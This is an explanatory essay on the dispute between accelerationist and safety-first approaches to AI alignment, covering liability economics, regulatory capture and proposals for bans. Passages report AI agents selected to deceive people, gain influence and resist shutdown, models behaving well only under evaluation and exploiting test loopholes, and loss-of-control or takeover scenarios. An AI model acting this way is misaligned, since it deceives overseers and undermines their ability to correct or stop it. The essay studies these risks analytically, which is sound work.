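# Accelerationist and safety-first approaches to AI alignment, and whether competition between approaches helps

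## What do accelerationists and safety-first advocates disagree about?

Accelerationists think many competing parties should develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible, with little regulation. Safety-first advocates think the pace and release of powerful AI should depend on evidence that it is safe. Leading figures in both camps say they want AI that serves human beings, but they disagree about how to get it. Accelerationists would let customers choose among rival products, while safety-first advocates would have laboratories and governments set conditions that developers must meet. Another idea, which belongs to neither camp in particular, is that the disagreement itself does some good because each side catches mistakes the other would make alone.

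### Whose intentions count?

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what people intend it to pursue, but this definition is incomplete until it specifies which people. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI assistant to write fifty fake customer reviews of his own restaurant. Fifty copies of the same stiff paragraph would fail him, while fifty convincing reviews in different voices would give him exactly what he wanted but harm the diners who believe them and the honest restaurant across the street.

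The convincing assistant has user alignment, meaning it does what the paying user wants, but it lacks public alignment, which also requires respect for the interests of people outside the transaction. Economists call the loss to the diners and the rival restaurant an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw nearly the same distinction. Direct alignment means that a system accomplishes its operator's goals, while social alignment also takes into account the system's effects on larger groups and on society. (The operator may be a company that runs the assistant, so direct alignment is slightly broader than user alignment.) They argue that direct alignment mostly requires engineers to make implementation more robust, whereas social alignment typically fails because one party's interests conflict with the group's, which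 better engineering can't resolve. To address those conflicts, they propose enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and creating new norms that apply to AI systems directly.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between user alignment and public alignment. The restaurant owner will drop an assistant that writes clumsy fakes, but only the law or the risk of embarrassment might give him a reason to drop one that writes good fakes. So the argument that customers reward alignment may be right about user alignment, but it is little evidence that they reward public alignment.

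An AI system could also act on goals that nobody gave it, a failure that belongs under neither heading. Such a system would fail both its user and the public. People in the field call this loss of control, and it is the oldest safety-first worry. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in this area, told NBC Los Angeles in 2023 that the core risk lies in creating "entities much smarter than us with misaligned objectives".

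### Where the two camps came from

People worried about losing control of AI long before the accelerationist movement formed in opposition. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, MIRI, co-founded by the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the risks of AI in 2005. A year later, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, the predecessor of LessWrong, a forum where people who shared the concern gathered. Many of them were also effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Technology entrepreneurs gave this community some money and goodwill, but the people driving AI development were mostly not part of it.

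Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a reaction to pessimism about technology and to effective altruism, which its name mocks. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, later started the chip company Extropic, and wrote anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes published his identity in 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says the idea came to him in late 2021 or early 2022, when he thought such pessimism was spreading and wanted to engineer a movement of "viral optimism" against it. He was blunter in a March 2023 online discussion, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), where he recalled that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he called the "hallmonitor complex".

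Jezos announced the e/acc movement on Twitter in May 2022. In July, he and bayeslord, a co-founder who has stayed anonymous, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from physics and evolution that a civilisation adapts better through varied, competing parties than under central control. It also argues that a hierarchy has no protection against corruption at its top, a point that recurs throughout the debate.

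In 2023 the disagreement spread beyond online forums. That March, a few months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. Two months later, AI leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement on the risk of human extinction. It was odd for developers to warn the public about their own product, and accelerationists found it suspicious.

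Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded in June 2023 with the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error" because, he argued, software has no goals of its own and people own and control it. He also asked what observation would ever prove the other side wrong. He divided those calling for regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. The names refer to the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol. In his account, the Bootleggers usually win, and the result is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep rivals out. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, after which, he wrote, the banks that were "too big to fail" grew much larger.

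In the essay, Andreessen questioned the goal of alignment: "Alignment with what? Human values. Whose human values?" He feared that a small coastal elite would pick the values for everyone. This is a serious objection to public alignment, because somebody has to decide which outside interests count and how much. It does not apply to user alignment, where the user decides. It also does not address the worry about loss of control, which he had dismissed on other grounds. In October, he wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023).

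The founders of e/acc did not reject alignment work. Bayeslord wrote, in a post that The New Atlantis quotes, that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". Reliability is close to user alignment, in which the product does what its buyer expects. A safety-first advocate would call this a small part of the alignment problem.

### Who holds what in late 2026

By September 2026 the dispute had become a central issue in American politics. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a Texas Public Radio guide from that month, describes at least seven factions, and neither camp is uniform.

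Some accelerationists put freedom first. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* embraces the movement partly for its "radically libertarian slant", and Verdon likewise distrusts central control. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, makes a more practical argument. According to Africanews, he says safety rules threaten small companies that cannot afford to comply.

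Others put national advantage first. Texas Public Radio calls them the "tech right" and names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, along with Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. They think the main danger of regulation is that China will overtake the United States. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said "We must win" in Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI firms use, also argues against a slowdown and for light regulation.

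Andreessen belongs to both strands of accelerationism, and his plan shows how they can conflict. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers and the West to dominate the field. But if anyone can download a model, people in China can too. Accelerationists who care most about freedom can accept that, but those who care most about beating China have a reason to want export controls and a government that favours its national champions, even though the movement opposes central control.

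Safety-first advocates disagree about whom to trust. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, which in his view did not take the dangers seriously enough. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning it trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, and it does so on the bet that a careful laboratory at the frontier is better than a careless one. Critics call this hypocrisy. In September 2026, Amodei and other chief executives called for the industry to slow down. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic, the company with the more cautious reputation, and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio.

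Those who want governments to decide instead come from both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, appeared at the same conference in Washington that month to demand restrictions and public oversight. They agree that companies should not decide, but they disagree sharply about China. Sanders wants a treaty with China and an immediate pause until scientists have established clear safety rules. Bannon wants a national regulator and wants to cut China off from American AI altogether.

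A third safety-first position is that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in all domains. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Sanders wants the ban to be permanent.

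Many people fit in neither camp. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and other AI ethicists think talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. According to Africanews, Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while working to keep regulation to a minimum. OpenAI is harder to place because its chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks about the dangers but accelerates anyway, while Brockman helped found a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration", which would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, so that they stay ahead of technologies that do neither.

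Verdon and the signatories of the 2023 pause letter both distrust a future in which a handful of laboratories decide. The signatories wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and Verdon attacks the large AI companies for seeking power over everyone else. Verdon wants more rivals to those companies, while the signatories want public authority, partly because the two sides expect competition to have different effects. The LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* attributes the main difference to whether one believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets".

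### Three claims that need separate tests

The market claim is that competition for customers will produce aligned AI. This claim is compatible with law. In the a16z essay, Andreessen relied on existing criminal law to deal with hackers, thieves and makers of bioweapons, and he was willing to ban new harmful uses as people identify them. He opposed restricting the technology itself in advance.

The leadership claim is that alignment needs laboratories, governments or both to set and enforce safety conditions. It combines a claim about laboratories with a claim about governments, and a person may accept only one of them, for example by trusting Anthropic but not Congress.

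The clash claim is that competition between opposed approaches produces a better outcome than either approach would alone. The New Atlantis presents accelerationism in this spirit, as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Someone can praise accelerationism as a corrective without wanting it to win.

Disproving one of these claims does not prove another. Markets may neglect outsiders, and governments may be too slow or too easily captured to do better, which is one reason to want nobody to build superintelligence. Or markets may deliver user alignment while public alignment needs enforced conditions, in which case the market and leadership claims are both right, but about different kinds of alignment. The two contradict each other only if they concern the same kind of alignment and the market claim is that competition alone is enough, which would make further enforcement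 unnecessary. The clash claim can be true even if both camps have the wrong remedy, provided that each exposes the other's errors. It can also be false when one camp is right, if pressure from its opponents only weakens a good policy.

The phrase "competing approaches" causes trouble of its own, because people use it for three different things:

- Rival firms compete to sell AI to the same customers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.
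- Rival research methods are different technical routes to the same goal. MIRI has looked for mathematical ways to make advanced AI safe, for instance, while other researchers try to train systems toward human goals.
- Rival political camps compete for laws and public opinion. Andreessen and his allies fund political committees, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match their spending.

Verdon groups several kinds of competition together on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he recommends it among ideas, firms and their products, governments and even currencies. But these kinds can vary separately. Two firms may compete hard for customers while training their models in almost the same way, and a single laboratory with no competitors could run five research methods side by side. Evidence that a variety of methods helps scientists find answers therefore doesn't show whether rival firms will cut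 corners on safety to ship first, and neither finding would show whether a fight between lobbyists produces good law.

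## How would a market produce aligned AI?

Verdon gave the fullest version of the market claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, when pressed on whether AI development needs more caution. His position was milder than e/acc slogans suggest. He accepted that people who deploy AI should pay for the damage it does and expected outside auditors to check it, but he objected to governments deciding in advance how much safety is enough.

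### Verdon's argument

Verdon said that whoever deploys an AI system "is liable for or should be liable for what ...". Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicines. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, a court can make the clinic pay. The clinic therefore avoids models that make many errors, and the developers of those models lose its business. In this way, Verdon argued, the market selects for AI that is reliable, safe and aligned. By "aligned" he meant that the systems "do what you want them to do".

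He expected the same pressure to settle how much firms spend on safety. Fridman read him four proposals that Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others had recently published. Independent auditors would have access to AI laboratories, and companies and governments would put a third of their AI research funding into safety. Companies would also have to adopt safety measures if they found dangerous capabilities in their models, and would be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

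Verdon called the fixed fraction arbitrary, because firms would spend whatever it took to reach the reliability customers demand. He thought auditing firms would appear without being required, since a clinic that can't test a model itself wants proof from someone other than the seller. He didn't address the proposal about dangerous capabilities. He worried that a close relationship between the largest companies and the government could give them a joint monopoly, and he asked for "separation of AI and state".

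Verdon also compares the market to breeding. He suggests treating a model as alive while servers are running copies of it. People pay to run the models they find useful, so useful models spread. He said that humans turned wolves into dogs in much the same way, and that dogs are "very aligned".

He also wants freely downloadable models to stay close behind the best commercial ones, so that no company gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Open models also let students and hobbyists join the research, and he thinks more participants will explore more possibilities.

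He then borrows an idea from quantum computing, his old field. Stray radiation can corrupt quantum bits, so engineers spread each piece of information across many of them, and damage to a few doesn't destroy it. People "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", Verdon said, so control over AI should be spread out too. With many independent developers, AI progress can survive the failure or corruption of any one of them. His example was OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Altman only weeks earlier and, in his view, had nearly destroyed the company.

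For all this to produce aligned AI, four things must hold:

- Buyers can see the quality that matters.
- Whoever causes a harm pays for it.
- People can correct mistakes after making them.
- Buyers reward models for good conduct and not for the appearance of it.

### Can buyers tell a safe model from an unsafe one?

Buyers can judge a chair by looking at it and a restaurant by eating there, but they cannot judge the quality of some products even after using them. Economists call these products credence goods. Car repair is an example. When a mechanic says he replaced a worn part, most drivers never find out whether the old part was worn, because the car runs either way.

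An AI model is partly a credence good, meaning that buyers can't fully judge its quality even after using it. A programmer who asks for a sorting function will know within a minute if it doesn't sort, but may learn about a security hole in it only when somebody breaks in two years later, or never. The clinic will soon hear about an assistant that insults patients, but it may never notice one that gives slightly poor advice to thousands of people, because some of them would have become ill anyway. Verdon's mechanism should therefore work best on failures that buyers can see.

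Buyers who rely on standard tests can miss that a model is unreliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A clinic that compared test scores would have had no reason to avoid the warm models, and its patients might have preferred them. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

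Fridman put a version of this objection to Verdon, saying that markets lack perfect information and that some participants manipulate others. Verdon replied that this is why people need freedom of information and speech. He has a point, because people can discover and report a model's failures without a regulator. A large hospital group can test a model on its own past cases, and journalists and rival firms have good reasons to publicise failures. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open model.

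A mechanic can tell whether a part was worn, but AI developers often can't tell whether their own models have a comparable fault. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and nobody can yet give a robust numerical assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Auditors, and critics who are free to speak, can therefore report only what someone has discovered. Developers also keep some of what they do know private, such as what data they used and which safety problems came up in development. Disclosing this information would help, although firms have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets.

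Even if auditors stay honest when the firms they examine pay them, customers pay for answers to their own questions. A clinic wants to know whether its AI assistant gets doses right, but it has little reason to pay to find out whether the same model helps swindlers write convincing letters to pensioners.

### Who pays for the harm?

Economists expect markets to make products safer for the people who buy them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as generally accepted in research on product safety, with liability law and regulation there to correct market failures. But the paper predicts that companies will invest too little in preventing externalities, such as harm to pedestrians from self-driving cars. It makes the same point about facial recognition, where, if no court or regulator would hold a developer responsible for misuse, the developer may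 dislike the misuse but find that safeguards cost more than they bring in.

Firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure and find that general-purpose AI meets the conditions for one. Their example of harm to outsiders is a fake intimate image of a real person.

The accelerationists' answer is liability, a standard economic remedy. If a firm must pay for injuries to outsiders, it will spend money to prevent them. But this makes the market claim depend on courts. Verdon's phrase "is liable for or should be liable for" combines the law as it stands with the law as he would like it to be. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law can handle AI, partly because so many parties share the responsibility. If the clinic's assistant recommends a fatal dose, the clinic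 can blame the company that built the application, which can blame the model's developer. The patient's family would then have to show which design choice caused the error, usually without access to the developer's records.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the share of the harm that a firm expects to pay. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose an accident would do 2,000 million dollars of harm, and a firm that spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance of causing it. If the firm spends s million dollars, the probability falls to 0.10·exp(−s/10), so every additional 10 million cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.7. The expected harm, meaning the probability times the damage, is 200·exp(−s/10) million dollars. A firm that bears a share L of the harm will choose s to minimise its own expected cost:

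s + L·200·exp(−s/10)

The firm should keep spending until one more million on safety saves it only one million in expected damages. At that point the derivative, 1 − 20L·exp(−s/10), equals zero, so s = 10·ln(20L). If L is 0.05 or less, even the first million costs at least as much as it saves, so the firm spends nothing.

| Share of the harm the firm bears (L) | Safety spending | Accident risk | Firm's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone, including the firm |
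|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 0.5% | 40 million | 40 million |
| 0.25 | 16 million | 2% | 26 million | 56 million |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10% | 10 million | 200 million |

As long as L is at least 0.05, halving the firm's share doubles the accident risk. As its share shrinks, the firm's own expected cost falls from 40 million to 10 million, while the cost to everyone rises from 40 million to 200 million. The firm in the bottom row could bear no malice, understand the risk perfectly, and still find that safety isn't worth the money.

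The same arithmetic partly supports Verdon's distrust of regulators. Suppose an overcautious official forced the firm to spend 60 million dollars. The accident would become very unlikely, but the total expected cost would be slightly over 60 million, compared with 56 million when the firm bears a quarter of the harm and nobody regulates it. So imperfect liability can be better than a badly chosen rule, though not in the bottom row, where almost any rule would be an improvement. Evidence is needed to tell which row the AI industry resembles, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

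### What if the firm cannot pay?

L can be small even if courts work perfectly, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. A party is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the harm it might do. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to take care or to buy liability insurance, since the insurance would mostly cover losses it would never have to pay.

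In the example, a start-up with 100 million dollars can lose at most 100 million of the 2,000 million in damage. Its L is 0.05, so it spends nothing on safety even if it is certain to lose in court. A company with 500 million dollars has an L of 0.25 and would spend 16 million on safety. Larger companies have more to lose, but their assets still limit what they can pay if the accident is large enough. The company with 500 million would spend the same 16 million if the accident would do 200,000 million dollars of harm, because either accident would bankrupt it. If it had to pay in full for the larger accident, it would spend 76 million.

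Verdon's enthusiasm for open models makes the problem harder. He wants whoever deploys an AI to be liable for it, but he also wants "every kid in their mom's basement" to have access. A teenager with a downloaded model can't compensate many victims. Criminal law partly addresses this because prison can deter people who have no money. Andreessen relied on it to deal with criminals who use AI, though it works less well for accidents than for deliberate crimes.

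Even a company with a very high market value may behave like a struggling one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers that are still start-ups must keep growing or risk losing their investors. Worry about the firm's survival then adds to the pressure to beat competitors. A manager who isn't sure the company will exist in two years also has little reason to spend money preventing an accident that might happen in ten, so care over rare disasters falls further below the efficient level.

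The paper's remedy is to require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic risks, so that insurers enforce minimum precautions. In the example, an insurer could charge the start-up a premium equal to the expected harm and lower it as the start-up spent more on safety. The start-up would then behave as though L were 1. A flat premium would not have this effect, because the start-up would pay the same however careful it was. The insurer therefore has to judge how safe the firm is, which is difficult because safety is hard to measure. An accelerationist could still prefer this scheme to detailed regulation because it relies largely on prices to make firms careful, although a government would have to make the insurance compulsory.

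Accelerationists can also point out that a firm loses customers as well as lawsuits after an accident. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 agreed that releasing risky models can damage users' trust, and that over the long term this might give firms more reason to be safe than short-term competition gives them to rush. Suppose a large firm expects to pay 100 million dollars in damages after an accident and to lose another 400 million in profits as customers leave. It will take as much care as if L were 0.25. This protects outsiders only if customers hear about the accident and care about people other than themselves, and whether customers have rewarded safety in practice is an empirical question. A careful firm may also lose customers to a rival that released its model sooner, a problem that economists study with models of races between firms.

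### What if the mistake cannot be corrected?

Buyers and sellers learn from failures. When a product hurts people, customers leave, and the maker fixes it or goes out of business. This works when each failure is small compared with the society that learns from it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that a public database already lists over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased lending decisions. People can learn from failures of this size. Grey and Segerie call a disaster "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but still allows recovery. After an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, they write, "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition".

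Liability stops working there too. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, observed that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy. If the same AI wiped out humanity, nobody would make them pay for the deaths, so their L in the calculation is zero for that accident. The expert concluded that developers have reason both to rush and to underinvest in safety.

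The developers would die too, and Verdon's general answer to calls for caution was that self-interested companies and consumers won't put money into things that harm them. The fear of death should restrain developers somewhat. But a self-interested owner weighs the risk to his own life against his own gains and ignores the risk to everyone else. If he would accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a vast fortune, he imposes the same risk on eight billion people who get no fortune.

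Verdon's better reply is that precaution might itself lead to an irreversible mistake. He thinks estimates of the probability of doom are sloppy. He also expects AI to improve along "one big exponential" without a sudden leap, and if he is right, people may see trouble coming. He considers it much more likely that a few companies and a government will monopolise AI and use it to control everyone else. Such a regime might last a very long time. If that is the likelier danger, entrusting AI to a few careful custodians could be the permanent mistake. The risk of a permanent mistake is therefore a reason to avoid both haste and concentrated power, but it doesn't show which is worse.

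Spreading control among many developers is supposed to protect against a permanent mistake, by analogy with quantum error correction. But error correction requires extra components, and unless their quality is above a certain threshold, they add more errors than the correction removes. Verdon explains this condition later in the interview, though he applies it only to hardware.

A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose three advisers vote on a yes-or-no question and err independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Adding participants improves a system if its members are mostly sound and worsens it if they are not.

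A single developer can cause some disasters. If each of twenty developers independently has a 1% chance per year of releasing something that spreads beyond anyone's control, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 18%. Having many developers makes tyranny harder, because a would-be tyrant has to capture most of the powerful AI systems. But it makes an engineered disease more likely, since that needs only one careless or malicious source, unless the developers also produce enough new defences to compensate. Much of the disagreement between Verdon and his critics comes from their fearing different disasters.

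The developers' failures must also be independent, as the advisers' failures were. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Verdon would probably take this as a reason for more variety. He has the same worry about the hardware supply chain, which depends heavily on Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. His company is developing a different kind of AI hardware, so he has a commercial interest in more variety.

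### What kind of model does selection favour?

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Verdon that competition puts AI systems through a kind of evolution, but draws the opposite conclusion. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must lead to more copies than others. AI systems satisfy all three, because companies build many different models, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

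Hendrycks then asks which traits will succeed. Suppose a company tells its AI agent to run a marketing campaign without breaking the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The competitor's agent may break the law only rarely, but it can do everything the lawful agent can do and more, so on average it will do better. Other companies must do the same or lose business. Meanwhile, they remove human checks because checks are slow and the agents seem to be doing well.

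Selection among AI agents could move quickly because software generations can pass in minutes. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread over many generations to be the ones that deceive people, gain influence and resist being switched off. This can happen without anyone wanting it. He argues that even if some developers build considerate AI, others will build less considerate systems that outcompete it.

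At the start of Hendrycks's story, the unscrupulous company's agents are aligned with their user but not with the public. Stronger liability would help, since he describes agents that risk getting caught when the fines are smaller than the profits. Companies lose control later, after they have removed the checks that would let them notice when an agent stops serving them too.

Verdon answered Hendrycks with his comparison to dogs, and the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich work out that answer in more detail in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that Lewontin's conditions fit the breeding of lapdogs as well as they fit the evolution of wolves, so they can't by themselves predict selfishness. The result depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies, and AI developers likewise decide which models to release and which to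 scrap. Engineers also design many improvements and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas biological evolution mostly works through small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it gives less support to the claim that competition will produce safe AI, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Such systems would be domesticated but still dangerous. The result depends on what the breeders want, and a fighting dog may suit its owner while terrifying the neighbours. Verdon's comparison is therefore better evidence for user alignment than for public alignment.

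Breeders also have to go by what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". This is a minor limitation with dogs, because people soon notice a dog that bites. But an AI that understood how humans were choosing among models might behave well only while they were choosing. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its motives to survive must already be selfish, so the objection presupposes the selfishness it needs to explain. They add that if natural selection were the cause, the deceit would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively.

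Their reply may show that natural selection isn't to blame, but it doesn't help buyers much. Buyers can end up rewarding false appearances even when no AI intends to deceive them. The models that researchers trained to sound warm didn't need a hidden plan to do well on tests. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Customers will notice the difference in daily use only where the failures are visible.

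Domestication can also end if AI systems go feral, Boudry and Friederich's term for copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a newer paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI that can evolve might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks the world is further from that point than they suggest. Hendrycks expects humans to lose control more gradually, as AI systems take over developing new AI systems and humans have less say in what the next ones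 are like.

Verdon favors open models, but they weaken his comparison with dog breeding. A breeder can stop a dangerous dog from having puppies. The developer of a closed model has similar power over it, and customers can press the developer to use that power. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't recall it, and anyone can copy and alter it, including people who want a dangerous model. Verdon could answer that most people want a helpful assistant, so helpful models would remain by far the most common. That seems likely, but it isn't reassuring if the danger comes from the worst models.

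## Why do others want laboratories and governments to lead?

Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Safety-first advocates conclude that somebody has to set conditions before developers build or release the most capable systems. They disagree about who should set them. Some trust careful laboratories, some want governments to regulate every laboratory, and some want governments to ban superintelligence.

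### Setting an example

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". It trains frontier models, tries to make them safer than its rivals' models, and hopes the rivals will copy its methods. They might do so because researchers who care about safety can leave a laboratory that neglects it, and because business customers who have seen one supplier's safety tests can ask the others for theirs. Regulators can also require every firm to adopt a practice that already works at one. Anthropic also argues that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so a careful laboratory that stayed behind the frontier could not do it.

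Some AI companies have copied a competitor's safety practice. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy stating which safeguards it would need before it trained or released models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents within a year. The practice was common by 2025, when Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a document, though they say most risk management is still voluntary. But copying a safety plan costs a company much less than holding back a profitable model when the plan requires it, and the number of plans is no evidence that companies will hold models back.

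The strategy also requires the careful laboratory to stay near the frontier, since other firms have little reason to imitate one that is falling behind. It therefore has to sell products and raise money like its rivals, but it must not speed them up more than it makes them safer. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the company was failing this test. According to Texas Public Radio, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

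### Rules for every laboratory

The proposals that Fridman read to Verdon came from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a paper by Bengio, Hinton and other researchers. Besides audits, safety spending and liability, they wanted developers to register large models and report incidents, and whistleblowers to have legal protection. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

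A rule reaches developers that would never follow an example. This matters when a single developer can cause a disaster, because the total risk then depends more on the least careful developers than on the most careful. In the earlier illustration, twenty developers, each with a 1% annual risk, together had about an 18% chance per year of at least one uncontrollable release. If five of them cut their own risk to 0.1% and the other fifteen change nothing, the combined chance falls only to about 14%. Even a rule that just halved every developer's risk would lower it to about 10%.

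This argument assumes that governments know what to require. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Rules must also apply to developers abroad, or dangerous work may move to wherever the rules are weakest. The argument also assumes that governments want more caution than the laboratories would choose for themselves, which is not always true.

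### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think neither good examples nor audits would save anyone. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers don't write a modern AI's goals line by line but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A superintelligence made this way would probably want something its makers never intended. It would also have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would be able to take them.

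Engineers usually need several failures to get such things right, but nobody would survive this failure to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a careful laboratory to kill everyone as surely as a careless one would. They want an international agreement to stop the work, with governments tracking the advanced chips it requires.

The disagreement depends mainly on whether alignment research could succeed in time. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% rather than near certainty has less reason to accept a permanent ban, but might still support a temporary one if researchers could use the time to lower the risk. Either ban also has to work everywhere, because if only some countries obeyed it, the least cautious country would be the one to build superintelligence.

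### Would established firms write the rules?

A fixed cost illustrates Andreessen's warning about regulatory capture. If every developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with ten employees might have to close. The large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more.

A common reply is that rules can apply only above a certain size. This would protect most start-ups, but not anyone who wants to release a frontier model for free. Safety-first advocates also point out that firms can capture regulators to keep rules weak. Some of the largest AI companies have lobbied for as little regulation as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety rules are mainly a plot by large companies.

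Capture is at least as much of a problem when laboratories lead by example, because a firm that writes its own standard can choose one it already meets. Even a ban could suit established firms, since they would keep selling their present models and nobody could legally build much better ones.

### Who would control the regulator?

Verdon's deeper objection is that power corrupts anyone who holds it, even careful people. All three proposals concentrate some power. Leadership by example requires a few companies to stay ahead, licensing gives officials a veto over new models, and a worldwide ban needs inspectors who can look inside data centres in every major country.

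Safety-first advocates answer that power may concentrate anyway. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and if one of them won a race to superintelligence, it might hold more power than any regulator. Advocates can also distinguish the power to stop a project from the power to use its results, because a regulator that can forbid a training run but has no models of its own is less frightening than a ministry that runs the only superintelligence.

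The power to stop AI development is also dangerous if officials use it selectively. A government could license its allies and use safety as a pretext to block its critics' models. Independent courts make that harder, and their independence matters at least as much as the wording of the safety rules.

### What would delay cost?

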